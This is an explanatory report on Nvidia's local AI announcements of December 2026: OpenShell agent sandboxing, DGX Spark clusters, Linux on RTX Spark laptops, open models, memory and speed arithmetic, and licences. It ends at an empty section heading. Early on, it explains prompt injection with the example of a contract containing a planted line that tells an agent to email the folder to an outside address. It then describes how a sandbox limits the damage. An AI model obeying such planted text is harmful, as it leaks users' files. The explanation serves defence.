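# Nvidia's local AI systems, OpenShell support for Perplexity, and open models that run on the user's device

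## What Nvidia announced in Washington in December 2026

Local AI means running an AI model on the user's own computer instead of sending every request to a company's data centre. On 1 December 2026 the American chipmaker Nvidia presented a group of products for this purpose at GTC, its technology conference, in Washington, D.C. One is software that limits what an AI agent can do on a computer. Another links up to eight small desktop machines so that together they can hold a very large model. Nvidia also announced early versions of the Linux operating system for laptops with its new RTX Spark chip, and several models that users can download and run themselves. Some of this was ready to use that week, and Nvidia promised other parts for 2027.

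### Models, agents and where they run

Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. They differ mainly in their weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Running the finished model to get an output is called inference. The model produces one token at a time, and a token is a piece of text, often part of a word. The computer uses the weights to work out the next token, adds it to the text so far and starts again. Since every step uses the weights, they have to be in fast memory, so the number of weights largely determines which computers can run the model. Cloud providers also usually bill by the token, which is why marketing for local machines often mentions token fees.

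A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness gives it tools to read files, run code and use online services to reach a goal. Suppose a user wants to know which contracts in a folder expire in March. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as one that lists files and one that opens them. The model then outputs a short piece of text in a fixed format, naming a tool and a file. The harness, which is the only part that accesses the disk, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. It sends all of this back to the model, which produces the next tool request. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of another request.

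The same loop makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, text in a file, message or web page gets an agent to act as if the user had given it an instruction. The user's request and the contents of the contracts reach the model as one run of tokens, and models have no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. If one contract contains a line telling the reader to email the whole folder to some address, the agent may do it. An ordinary program would only display the line. According to Ynetnews' *NVIDIA wants AI agents everywhere*, agents that open applications, search files and send information onwards need stronger controls than a standard app.

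A cloud assistant's model weights are stored on the provider's servers. The user's device sends the request and any relevant files to those servers, which run the model and return the answer. The provider decides which models to offer and can withdraw one. The user needs no special hardware and can use models that run only in the developer's data centres. For example, the search company Perplexity sells a cloud agent named Computer, and Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that its paying subscribers can choose. OpenAI does not release that model's weights, so users cannot run it on their own devices. Local execution depends on open models, whose weights users can download, sometimes under a licence that sets limits.

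When an assistant runs locally, the weights, the harness and the files are all on the user's machine. In August 2026, Perplexity launched a local version of its agent, called Portable Computer. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, reported that the agent's model, its work and any documents it handles "can all stay on the machine". However, an agent on local hardware may still search the web, open an online mailbox or use a stronger cloud model, and each of these sends data off the machine.

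### The announcement under its four heads

GTC Washington ran from 1 to 3 December at the Ronald Reagan Building and other venues in the city, after a day of workshops on 30 November. On the conference website, Nvidia (2026) invited policymakers and public-sector professionals as well as developers. The title of the main text about personal computers, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026), suits that audience. Nvidia published this description of the products on its blog on 1 December and changed it on 2 December. Two press releases published the same day as the post cover some of the same material, as well as servers, robots, vehicles and drug design.

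According to Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, the United States had closed routes used to smuggle graphics chips into China, and the price of renting such chips in Asian data centres had then fallen. Martindale writes that Nvidia wanted people to run models locally instead.

Nvidia's news on 1 December was mostly software and models, and most of the machines they run on were already on sale. RTX Spark is a chip for Windows computers that combines a processor and a graphics chip with up to 128 gigabytes of unified memory, which both share. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) listed RTX Spark laptops from six manufacturers as available on 28 October. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced the release of compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI three weeks later. Nvidia also sells the DGX Spark, a small desktop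 computer for AI work, and a larger machine, the DGX Station.

**Agent security.** OpenShell is a program from Nvidia that runs an agent inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The user or an administrator sets these limits in a policy. Delgado gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test in one project without asking permission at each step, while the rest of the system stays off limits. On 1 June, SiliconANGLE (2026) described OpenShell as a tool that Nvidia had recently launched. In Washington in December, Nvidia announced its spread to other companies' agents, above all Portable Computer and Arc, a desktop agent from the business-software company ServiceNow.

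Nvidia's press release on agents lists Perplexity among ten American companies that have "adopted" OpenShell, but Perplexity's users did not yet have it when the release came out. On the same day, Delgado wrote that Perplexity was enabling OpenShell as a beta, or test version, in its Windows app, "coming later this week", and told readers to watch an Nvidia account on X for news of its availability. The available sources don't show whether the beta had reached users by 6 December.

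The strongest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for one desktop computer to hold. Nvidia's Sync app can now set up as many as eight DGX Sparks to work as one system. Delgado says a group of this size can run Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta.

RTX Spark laptops come with Windows. Nvidia has worked with open-source developers to get Linux running on them, and people can now try two versions, Omarchy and Canonical's Ubuntu. Nvidia labels both experimental and warns that compatibility may vary by device and workload.

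Nvidia named four models in the announcement. It makes Nemotron 4 Super and Nemotron 3.5 Decision, the latter for making quick choices inside an application or agent. Meta makes Muse Spark Open, and the AI company Thinking Machines makes Inkling 2 Mini.

| Head | Item | Status in the week of 1 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent security | OpenShell itself | Available; on the market since June or earlier | SiliconANGLE |
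| Agent security | OpenShell in the Windows app of Portable Computer | Beta, promised for "later this week"; arrival by 6 December unconfirmed | Delgado |
| Agent security | OpenShell in ServiceNow's Arc | Unclear: "coming" to Arc in one sentence, already the basis of Arc in another | Delgado |
| Hardware clusters | Sync app for up to eight DGX Sparks | Available | Delgado |
| Operating systems | Ubuntu on RTX Spark laptops | Experimental; certain devices only | Delgado |
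| Operating systems | Omarchy on RTX Spark laptops | Experimental; ASUS and Dell devices only | Delgado |
| Models | Muse Spark Open | Available, by Nvidia's account, for a cluster of eight DGX Sparks | Delgado |
| Models | Inkling 2 Mini | New; availability unconfirmed | Delgado |
| Models | Nemotron 3.5 Decision | New; availability unconfirmed | Nvidia (2026) |
| Models | Nemotron 4 Super | Promised for early 2027 | Nvidia |

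Nemotron 4 Super was not yet available when Nvidia announced it, though some of the wording could suggest otherwise. Nvidia's press release on open models dates the model to early 2027 and describes its architecture as "slated to deliver" the highest efficiency in its class. But the summary at the top of the release says in the present tense that the model "delivers the highest efficiency in its class" and generates tokens five times faster, and the headline on Martindale's article lists it among the models that Nvidia "debuts" at the conference. The figures are Nvidia's forecasts, and no outsider could yet check them on the finished model.

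Outside reporting on the rest of the announcement adds little testing. Öz (2026), in *NVIDIA, Local Yapay Zekayı Yeni Bir Seviyeye Taşıyor*, a Turkish news article of 3 December, describes OpenShell, the clusters, Linux and the models much as Nvidia does, and repeats its example of a coding agent allowed to edit one project folder.

### How the pieces fit together

Each part of the announcement concerns a different layer of one system. The bottom layer is an operating system and hardware with enough memory for a model's weights. The model runs on that layer, a harness turns it into an agent, and the agent runs inside a sandbox. Once the beta is out, a person with an RTX Spark laptop could have all of these on one machine, with an open model in the laptop's memory, Portable Computer as the harness, and OpenShell as the sandbox. According to Releasebot, Portable Computer already keeps its models,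 tools, local search, task queue and orchestrator (the part that directs the work) on the device.

The sandbox has to be separate from the model because of prompt injection. Training can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it cannot guarantee that the model will refuse every time. If the policy blocks a folder or a network address and the sandbox works properly, the model cannot reach it, even when following a planted instruction. The email in the earlier example is not sent if the policy blocks the mail service. However, sending mail is a common reason to want an agent, and if the user has allowed it, the sandbox may let the message through.

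The layers are to some degree interchangeable. Rastogi noted that Hermes Agent, another agent program, was adding OpenShell in October, and ServiceNow has its own agent in Arc. But some products on Nvidia's list may not work with others. When Portable Computer came out in August, Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia and perplexity partner to bring ai to local hardware* reported that Perplexity was not working on a version that would run across several DGX Sparks, though it did not rule one out for later. Unless that has changed, Perplexity's agent cannot use the eight-machine cluster, and Portable Computer cannot locally run the very large models that need it. Nvidia also announced the OpenShell beta for the Windows app, so an owner who replaces Windows with experimental Ubuntu may not get it.

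An RTX Spark computer can run models of up to 120 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE. That is large for a personal computer but well short of the most capable open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters according to Delgado. Anyone who wants a stronger model than the laptop can hold has to buy more machines or send part of the work to the cloud. Using the cloud costs less at first but gives up some of the intended benefits of running the model locally.

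### The claims of privacy and control

Besides savings on token fees, Nvidia makes two main claims for all this, one of which is privacy. Delgado's title promises "private, secure access" to models and agents, and the post describes clusters as "keeping data local". Walker had made the claim more carefully two weeks before, writing that running supported models locally "keeps locally processed code and files on the PC". That version is nearly true by definition, and it does not cover the web searches an agent makes, the online accounts it opens or the steps it passes to a cloud model. According to Releasebot, Perplexity requires the user's approval before a task on Portable Computer goes to the cloud. How much privacy this gives depends on what the user can see when approving, and on whether other traffic leaves the machine without approval.

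Nvidia's other claim is about control, and it conflates two kinds of control. Delgado writes that open-source technologies let users control which models they run, and where and how they run them. This is control over the system. A user with the weights on disk can keep a model after its maker has moved on to another, train it further, or change the operating system underneath. OpenShell gives control over what the agent may read, run and contact while it works. A person can easily have one kind without the other. Someone who owns the machine and picked the model may still run an agent with access to every file on the disk. An employee whose company writes a strict policy for a work laptop has a well-contained agent but hardly any say over the system.

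## Computers that can hold a large model

### What counts as local

Execution is local when both the model and the software that uses it run on the user's own hardware. A desktop app that sends every request to a cloud model does not meet this definition, even if it is installed on the user's computer and opens the user's files. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is one way to check, since a local model will keep answering. Some products combine local and cloud processing. CyberLink's photo editor PhotoDirector lets users choose between them depending on the task, according to Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026), and Perplexity's Portable Computer can pass parts of a local job to any of more than 15 cloud models.

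A private server runs the model on a machine that the user or the user's employer controls, and other computers reach it over a network. *Two Qwen3 Models on One DGX Spark* (Devashish, 2026) describes a small setup of this kind, with agents on a workstation and the models on a DGX Spark on the same network. For one person who owns both machines, this is little different from running the model locally, but in a company, the people who run the server can usually log what employees send to it. Nvidia's free PAIR program, still in beta, does something similar at home by passing a model request from one PC to another that is idle.

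### The machines and what they cost

RTX Spark laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026. *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026), published the day before, gives technical details and speed tests. The chip's processor has 20 cores, and Rastogi gives the chip's peak speed as 1 petaflop, a million billion calculations a second, on 4-bit numbers. For large models, memory matters more than peak speed. In most PCs with a graphics card, a model runs fast only if it fits in the card's own memory, which is often 24 GB or less. With unified memory, the graphics chip can use most of a pool of up to 128 GB, but this memory is slower than a good graphics card's, and the operating system and open programs also need some of it. Tom's Hardware found Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra impressive in local AI and less so in games (*We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop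 Ultra*).

The DGX Spark uses a related chip, the GB10, and has the same amount of memory and the same rated peak speed. It runs Nvidia's version of Ubuntu Linux and has fast network ports for connecting several machines. According to a technical guide for the software library llama_cpp_ex, 121 of the nominal 128 gigabytes are visible to programs.

The larger DGX Station is a desktop computer with a data-centre-class processor and graphics chip. Nvidia gave no price when it introduced the Windows version in June. Even this machine is too small for the largest open models. Nvidia's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains how to run GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on two linked Stations.

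A worldwide shortage of memory chips has raised prices sharply. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reports that the DGX Spark cost $3,999 at launch and that buyers could still find one near that price in September. Nvidia's recommended price had reached $4,699 by then. On 2 October the company raised it to $6,995 and introduced a 64 GB version, which only its partners sell. Dell's costs $4,999, more than the 128 GB model recently cost.

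| Machine | Memory | US price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, Nvidia's own price | 128 GB | $6,995 | October 2026 |
| GB10 desktop, in stock at a maker's store | 128 GB | $7,901 | 28 November 2026 |
| GB10 desktop from Dell | 64 GB | $4,999 | October 2026 |
| RTX Spark, cheapest | 128 GB | $5,999.99 | 28 November 2026 |
| AMD Strix Halo, cheapest | 128 GB | $3,499.99 | 28 November 2026 |
| Apple Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | 256 GB | about $12,300 | November 2026 |

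The November prices for 128 GB machines come from Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which checked the manufacturers' US stores. ASUS listed a GB10 desktop at $5,999 but had sold out. Strix Halo, a rival chip from AMD, also has unified memory, and a buyer who only wants memory capacity can get it for much less with that chip. The Mac's price is from Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio*.

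Gavois (2026), in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go*, attributes most of the memory shortage to Nvidia's demand for high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind it builds into its best data-centre chips. Memory makers that devote more capacity to it have less left for the kind used in laptops and small desktops. The shortage also affects conventional machines. Dell's Pro Max 18 Plus, a heavy laptop for AI work, doubled in price in 14 months to $18,600, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia RTX Spark challenges Dell Pro Max 18 Plus*.

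### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Developers have commonly released weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB. Quantisation reduces this by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values, and the software stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights so that these values suit the range of numbers in that block. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model takes 13.5 GB. That fits on a graphics card with 24 GB, the minimum Nvidia gives for running Portable Computer on a card.

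Real files are bigger than this calculation gives, because the scaling factors take up space and developers often leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In a technical post of 22 October, Nvidia (2026) puts its 4-bit version of GLM 5.3 at about 470 GB. At exactly four bits for each of its 753 billion parameters, the model would take up only 377 GB, so the true average is close to five bits. At that rate the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 17 GB, which still fits on the card but leaves less room for anything else.

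The remaining memory has to hold the context, which is all the text the model is working from. For each token in the context, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them at each step. A model with 64 layers that each store 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per token, at two bytes a number, needs 64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 megabytes, per token. A context of 8,000 tokens then takes about 2 GB, which can fit alongside the model on a 24 GB card. A context of 128,000 tokens takes about 34 GB, which is more than the card's total memory. Many recent models store less per token, but the total still grows with the context, and agents fill a context quickly because the harness adds every file and tool result to it.

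By the same calculation, a model with 120 billion parameters, SiliconANGLE's limit for an RTX Spark computer, needs 60 to 75 GB for its weights, which leaves ample room for the context and Windows. Counting only the weights, a 128 GB machine could hold a model with around 200 billion parameters. This is consistent with Nvidia's *Run Local AI Agents with Faster Models and Multi-Node Clustering* (2026), which puts the limit for two DGX Sparks at about 400 billion.

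Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026). Its weights would take 408 GB at exactly four bits each, or 510 GB at five bits, the average for GLM 5.3. Four DGX Sparks have 512 GB in total, so the five-bit version would leave only 2 GB for four operating systems and the context. Eight machines have 1,024 GB, enough to hold the model at 8 bits, with 816 GB of weights, but not at 16.

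Some owners fit a large model on fewer machines by rounding its weights to fewer bits. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* (2026) describes a version of GLM-5.2 that keeps the most-used weights at 4 bits and the rest at 2, which fits 744 billion parameters into 272 GB on three DGX Sparks. The post *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B* on Nvidia's developer forum describes a user running a 550-billion-parameter model on two machines at roughly 2 bits per weight, with a speed of 5.2 tokens per second. Rounding loses information, so a large model at 2 bits may well give worse answers than a smaller one at 4.

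### How fast one machine can answer

A model that fits may still be slow. To produce a token, the chip has to read from memory every weight it uses for that token, and on these machines the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. That sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory in a second. Nvidia lists it as 273 GB per second for the GB10. The chip has to read all of a dense model's weights for every token. At 4 bits, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 13.5 GB, so the GB10 can produce at most about 20 tokens per second (273 ÷ 13.5).

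Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this. Most of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token, so the chip reads only those. A model with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits reads 1.5 GB per token and can generate at most 182 tokens per second, whatever its total size. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the routing step may pick different ones for the next token. These models suit a machine like the DGX Spark, which has a lot of memory for its price but not very fast memory.

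Independent tests support the arithmetic fairly well. The hardware site StorageReview ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from Alibaba, at 4 bits on several desktops, and Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collected the results. Dell's 64 GB GB10 machine produced 11.0 tokens per second for one user, with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. A 128 GB version produced 11.2 in another StorageReview review, so the extra memory made almost no difference for a model that fits in either.

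Two posts on Nvidia's forum cover other models. In *Gemma4 Benchmarks on double DGX Sparks Ray Cluster and single DGX*, a user compares two of Google's models at 16 bits, one dense and one with about 4 billion active parameters. *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* reports on a much larger mixture-of-experts model after weeks of tuning. The fastest result here comes from a hobbyist and appears in RigBase's *DGX Spark* (2026).

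| Model on one GB10 machine | Weights read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, dense, 16 bits | 62 GB | 4.4 | 3.7 | *Gemma4 Benchmarks on double DGX Sparks Ray Cluster and single DGX* |
| Qwen3.8 27B, dense, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 20 | 11.0 | Voltgrid News |
| Gemma 4 26B, 4B active, 16 bits | 8 GB | 34 | 23.4 | *Gemma4 Benchmarks on double DGX Sparks Ray Cluster and single DGX* |
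| Nemotron 3 Super 120B, 12B active, 4 bits | 6 GB | 46 | 23.5, with drafting | *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark* |
| Qwen4 35B, 3B active, 8 bits | 3 GB | 91 | 79.4, with drafting | RigBase |

The two Gemma models make the clearest comparison because the same person tested them on the same machine in the same format. They are close in total size, yet the mixture-of-experts model was over six times faster. XRPL Commons' *50+ Tokens/sec on a Desktop* estimates that real systems typically reach 50 to 70 per cent of the ceiling, partly because the chip must also read the stored keys and values. The last two rows of the table show this less clearly because both used drafting, a software method that gets more than one token from a reading of the weights and is explained at the end of this section.

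A speed of 11 tokens per second is enough for a person reading along, because it is roughly eight English words per second and few people read that fast. But an agent may generate thousands of tokens of notes and tool requests before it has a result to show. Generating 5,000 tokens takes about seven and a half minutes at 11 tokens per second, compared with about one minute at 79.

StorageReview tested RTX Spark in compact desktops, not laptops. A thin laptop with the same chip could slow down as it heats up during a long job. The ASUS desktop produced 13.1 tokens per second on the Qwen model. Its small lead over the DGX Spark's chip may not mean much, because it ran Windows while the Dell ran Linux, and the review gives no prompt length. The fastest machine in the group for a single user was Corsair's $3,999.99 desktop, at 19.8 tokens per second. Its Intel graphics card has a bandwidth of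 608 GB per second, more than twice the GB10's.

The ranking changed when the machines handled several requests at once. At eight requests, ASUS's machine produced 40.0 tokens per second in total, or about 5 per request, while Corsair's produced 35.4 in total and Dell's 35.3. Handling requests together raises the total because the chip can read a weight once and apply it to all eight texts, though each request runs more slowly. The total speed matters for agents that split a job among several helpers.

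The ceiling also leaves out the time a model needs to process its prompt. The model can process all the prompt's tokens together, so this stage depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. Tom's Hardware used a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions and found that most of the work was processing prompts. Apple's M5 Ultra has 1.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, over four times the GB10's, but that helps less when an agent reads a lot and writes little. A long prompt also slows the answer, because the chip must read more stored keys and values for each new token.

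### Joining machines together

Delgado writes that users can cable up to four DGX Sparks directly to each other, while a cluster of eight needs a network switch. Owners had already built such clusters without official help. *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report* describes how a forum user connected eight machines from ASUS and Lenovo to one MikroTik switch, using two cables that each split into four. Nvidia announced official support for eight machines in October and added the update to its Sync app in December. At $6,995 each, eight machines cost $55,960 before the switch and cables.

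*How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) describes how OpenFaaS, a small software company, bought two DGX Sparks and then two more, a purchase Ellis calls "painful and hard to justify". Together, the four could hold models too large for any single consumer graphics card. In Ellis's experience, the larger models work more slowly than a 27-billion-parameter model but need much less supervision.

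The usual way to get fast answers is to store a slice of every layer on each machine. For each token, the machines read their slices at the same time and calculate partial results, which they must combine over the network before the next layer can start. Eight machines have eight times the memory bandwidth of one, so in principle they could be eight times as fast, but they lose much of that gain waiting for the network. Each exchange is small, but exchanges happen in every layer for every token, so even short delays add up.

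In Nvidia's own October measurements, Qwen3.8 27B went from roughly 12 tokens per second on one machine to 52 on eight, a speed-up of only 4.43 times. This test used new communication software that Nvidia was still evaluating, and without it the speed-up was 3.05 times. Speed also less than doubled on two machines in the Gemma tests, where the dense model gained about 50 per cent and the mixture-of-experts model only 15 per cent, because a machine that reads few weights per token spends a larger share of its time on communication.

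In the December announcement, Delgado also reports that eight machines trained a small language model more than seven times faster than one did. The October post gives the speed-up as 7.79 times, or 97.4 per cent of a perfect eight. This was pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a model, and the model had 896.5 million parameters. A model that small fits many times over in one DGX Spark. In the standard way of training such models, each machine holds a full copy and processes its own share of the text, and the machines exchange results only after each large batch. When a large model is split across machines to answer a question, they must exchange data at every layer, and each token depends on the one before. The training result therefore indicates little about how fast a cluster answers.

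The available sources give no measured speed for Muse Spark Open on eight DGX Sparks, although Delgado uses the model to advertise the cluster. At 4 bits, the model's 42 billion active parameters take up 21 GB, which the cluster must read for each token. The eight machines can read a combined 2,184 GB per second, so the ceiling is 104 tokens per second before network delays. The closest comparison is Nvidia's test of the full GLM 5.3, which is slightly smaller in total size. With drafting on, the cluster produced 31 tokens per second for one user. A similar speed is a reasonable guess for Muse Spark Open.

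In the same test, with eight requests sharing the cluster, Nvidia lists 18 tokens per second per user but a total of only 67, or about 8 each. The average is probably lower because some requests waited while the machines processed the prompts of others. The cluster processed prompts at 1,600 tokens per second. At that rate, a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 5 seconds, and one of 100,000 would take at least a minute.

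Two machines may be the better buy for many people. Classmethod's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units* reports 76 tokens per second for a model with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. That is more than twice the speed of GLM 5.3 on eight machines. Less than two months earlier, the same author had measured 55 tokens per second with an older release of the model and a slower connection.

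### Faster software on the same machines

Much of the improvement in 2026 came from software. The most important technique is a form of drafting called multi-token prediction. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main one, predicts the next few tokens, and the full model then checks them all in one pass. If the draft contains four tokens and the first three match the full model's choices, the software keeps those three, replaces the fourth with the full model's choice and starts again from there. The computer has then produced four tokens in about the time it takes to read the weights once. Quality doesn't suffer, because the full model determines every final token. A machine that uses drafting can therefore exceed the ceiling calculated earlier, which assumes one reading per token.

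In June, Nvidia's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) reported that this and a second improvement had doubled the speed of dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen models in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. Mixture-of-experts models with 35 billion parameters ran 1.6 times as fast. They gained less because each guessed token may need different experts, so the checking pass has to read more weights. Nvidia measured these speeds on a GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. It also claimed a 2.6-times speedup for Qwen3.6 35B on the DGX Spark, but the comparison was with another company's 4-bit version of the model, so part of that gain comes from a better model file.

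By September Nvidia was reporting further gains of up to 1.9 times in llama.cpp on the same card, and up to 1.4 times on pairs of DGX Sparks with vLLM, another open-source program. Multiplying all these factors together would be a mistake because they apply to different models and machines, and each starts from a different baseline.

The benefit also depends on what the model is writing. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) gives results from October, when Nvidia tested a drafting feature named DSpark with its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model on a 64 GB DGX Spark. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, speed rose 73 per cent, from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens per second. On two more general sets of prompts, it rose 45 to 48 per cent. A draft model guesses code correctly more often than ordinary prose because code follows strict patterns.

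## The open models and what "open" covers

### Weights, data, code and licence

A developer who calls a model open may have published its weights, its training data, the code that trains or runs it, or all of these, under a free or restrictive licence. Running a model locally requires only the weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes two terms that marketing often confuses. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run the trained weights. It is open source if the training data and code are also released, so that others can replicate, modify or study it. Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's models have open weights. Most fully open-source models, such as OLMo from the non-profit institute Ai2, come from research groups.

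The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks for a little less than Lambert does. It requires a data recipe, a description detailed enough for someone else to assemble similar data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with one. But Mozilla also describes a fully open release by a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

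Outsiders who have the training data can check whether it included the questions from a test the model did well on. If they also have the code, they could in principle rebuild the model, but hardly anyone with a desktop computer has the computing power for that. Desktop users depend mainly on the weights and the licence, because the licence determines whether they may also use the model in a commercial product.

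The licences of the announced models differ a good deal. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The model is still not open source in Lambert's sense, since the company is not known to have released the training data. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free. That wording suggests that free use doesn't extend to everyone, whereas the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out discrimination against any person, group or field of work. A company planning to build a product on Meta's model would need to read the terms first.

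Nvidia's *LLM Info* lists OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, as the licence for all Nemotron 3.5 models. Nemotron 3 Super remains under an older Nvidia licence because the company did not relicense earlier models. Lambert treats Nemotron as the main example of a middle position, since Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it. For example, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a download page for a compressed copy of one 3.5 model, links to Nvidia's collections of data for both the first and the later stages of training.

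| Model | Weights | Training data | Code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 4 Super | Promised for early 2027 | Not announced; earlier Nemotrons came with part of it | Not announced | Not announced |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | Promised for mid-December 2026 | Not confirmed; earlier Nemotrons came with part of it | Not confirmed | OpenMDW-1.1, if Nvidia's rule for the 3.5 family holds |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Out since 20 November 2026 | No release known | Runs in open-source programs; no training code known | Apache 2.0 |
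| Muse Spark Open | Out since 15 October 2026 | No release known | Code for running and further training | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |

Mozilla's rankings have a separate label for weights that a company has promised but not released. Both of Nvidia's models fit that label in the first week of December 2026.

### Nemotron 4 Super

Nvidia intends Nemotron 4 Super for agents that work for a long time on coding or office tasks. *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the Nemotron 4 family as multimodal, meaning it handles more than text. Nvidia is developing it with a group of companies that includes Mistral, Databricks and Perplexity. Ultra, for harder tasks, and Lightning, for routine, low-cost ones, will follow Super. The report doesn't give Super's context length, licence or parameter count, and without the parameter count readers can't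 tell which machines will run it.

In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) repeated the one press figure for the model's size, a trillion parameters, from a report by The Information that cited people working on the project. A model that large would need about 500 GB at 4 bits, far more than one DGX Spark has. But the figure may well refer to the Ultra model, since Nemotron 3 Ultra already had 550 billion parameters.

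The previous Super is a better guide, though an uncertain one. Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and a context of up to a million tokens. It combines attention layers, whose stored keys and values take up more memory as the text grows, with Mamba layers, which each keep a single fixed-size summary and update it with each new token. The summary loses detail, so the designers kept some attention layers to look things up exactly. For an agent that has read hundreds of files, this combination can save many gigabytes of memory. If Nemotron 4 Super is about as large as its predecessor, it will fit on one DGX Spark.

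Nvidia's claim that the new model generates tokens five times faster is hard to interpret. 杨 reports up to five times the token throughput on coding, mathematics and multilingual benchmarks, but doesn't name the model or hardware that Nvidia used for comparison. Throughput usually means the total output of a data-centre chip for all the users it serves at once, so one person at a desktop may see a much smaller gain. The gain also depends on what the model is compared with. The report on Nemotron 3 Super gives inference gains of up to 2.2 times against one baseline and up to 7.5 times against another.

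### Nemotron 3.5 Decision

An agent makes many small choices between longer pieces of work, such as which tool to use, which helper to give a job to, and whether a request is too hard for the model it is using. Nvidia designed Nemotron 3.5 Decision for these choices. According to 杨, Nemotron 3.5 Decision has 8 billion parameters and is due in mid-December. 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) gives the same size and date in nearly identical wording, so it hardly counts as a second confirmation.

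A general chat model can make the same choices, but more slowly. If a customer writes that a company has charged her twice, a chat model may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning and then a polite paragraph, from which the harness has to extract the one word it needs, "billing". A decision model is trained to read the situation and choose more or less directly from a list of options. Most of its work is reading the prompt, which is much faster per token than writing. At 4 bits, 8 billion parameters take up about 4 GB, so if the model is dense, a DGX Spark could generate up to 68 tokens per second, and an answer of one or two tokens would take a few hundredths of a second after the prompt is read. A dense 27-billion-parameter model that first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning needs about four minutes on the same machine, even at its maximum of about 20 tokens per second.

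Short answers are also useful because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. When each option is a single token, the harness can compare their probabilities, act only when one is clearly highest, and pass the doubtful cases to a person. This works only if the probabilities match how often the model is right, which a buyer would have to test on its own cases. Nvidia also calls the model post-trainable, so a company could train it further on its own past tickets.

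杨's report gives the examples of sorting customer-service tickets, choosing a specialist tool, and deciding whether to send a complex request to a larger model or a human. On a local system, this last decision can also determine what data leaves the machine. If the larger model runs in the cloud, escalating a request by mistake sends data out unnecessarily, while failing to escalate one that needs it leaves the user with a poor answer. ServiceNow's Arc already routes requests this way with Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard software, although Delgado doesn't connect that software with the new model.

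At about 4 GB, Nemotron 3.5 Decision should run on almost any recent laptop with enough free memory, and a more powerful laptop should be able to run it alongside a bigger model. Its architecture, context length and any benchmark results were still unconfirmed in early December, so no public test yet supports the claim in Nvidia's press release that it makes "fast, accurate choices".

### Inkling 2 Mini

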